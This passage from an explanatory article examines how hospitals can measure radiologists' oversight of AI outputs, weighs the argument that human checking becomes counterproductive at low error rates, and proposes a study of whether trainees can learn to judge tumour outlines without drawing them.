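The share of wrong outputs that radiologists correct is the measure closest to the purpose of oversight, but a hospital can easily mismeasure it. Suppose a system is wrong on 60 scans in a year and radiologists correct 45 of them. The next year it is again wrong on 60, but they correct only 30, so the share falls from 75% to 50%. If the hospital learns about errors only when a radiologist corrects one, it sees 45 errors in the first year and 30 in the second, and concludes that the system has improved. It needs another way to find the errors that nobody noticed, such as biopsy results.

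The hospital should also count how often radiologists change outputs that were right. Otherwise, someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

### The case for letting some skills go

These measures take time, and one can argue that much of it would go to protecting skills that medicine will soon not need. Wu points out that when CT and MRI arrived, radiologists learned to read cross-sections of the body, and some of their skills with ordinary X-rays became less important. Wu sees little reason for radiologists to keep doing repetitive or computational tasks that AI does reliably. Tanner cites a Harvard-led study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model now two years old, matched or outperformed well-trained physicians at triage and diagnosis.

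As systems improve, human checking can even become harmful. Suppose a radiologist corrects 60% of a system's wrong outlines but also spoils 2% of its correct ones. If the system is wrong on 10% of 1,000 outlines, the radiologist corrects 60 and spoils 18. If it is wrong on 1%, the radiologist corrects 6 and spoils about 20. Checking breaks even at an error rate *e* where

0.6 × e = 0.02 × (1 − e)

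This gives 3.2%. Below that rate, the hospital would have more correct outlines if nobody touched them.

This is a strong argument, and Adusumalli's doubts about human vigilance support it. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A radiologist who trims a few pixels from a good outline does much less harm than a system that misses half a tumour. The system's error rate can also rise without warning when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients, so someone has to watch for this. Wu adds that some hospitals will have little or no AI, so radiologists must be able to practise safely with or without it.

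Wu's condition for handing over a task is that you understand it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. This suggests that radiologists need to be able to judge a tumour outline but not necessarily draw one. They could probably stop tracing edges by hand without much loss to patients, just as they no longer need to calculate a tumour's volume themselves, but they would still have to notice when an outline includes swelling.

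It isn't clear that people can keep the skill of judging outlines without the skill of drawing them. Today's experts learned to judge outlines partly by drawing them, and a trainee who only approves or corrects the AI's outlines may never learn to see the edge. Researchers could test this by having one group of trainees draw every outline from scratch while another only corrects the AI's, then asking both groups to find the errors in outlines from a system that neither has used.
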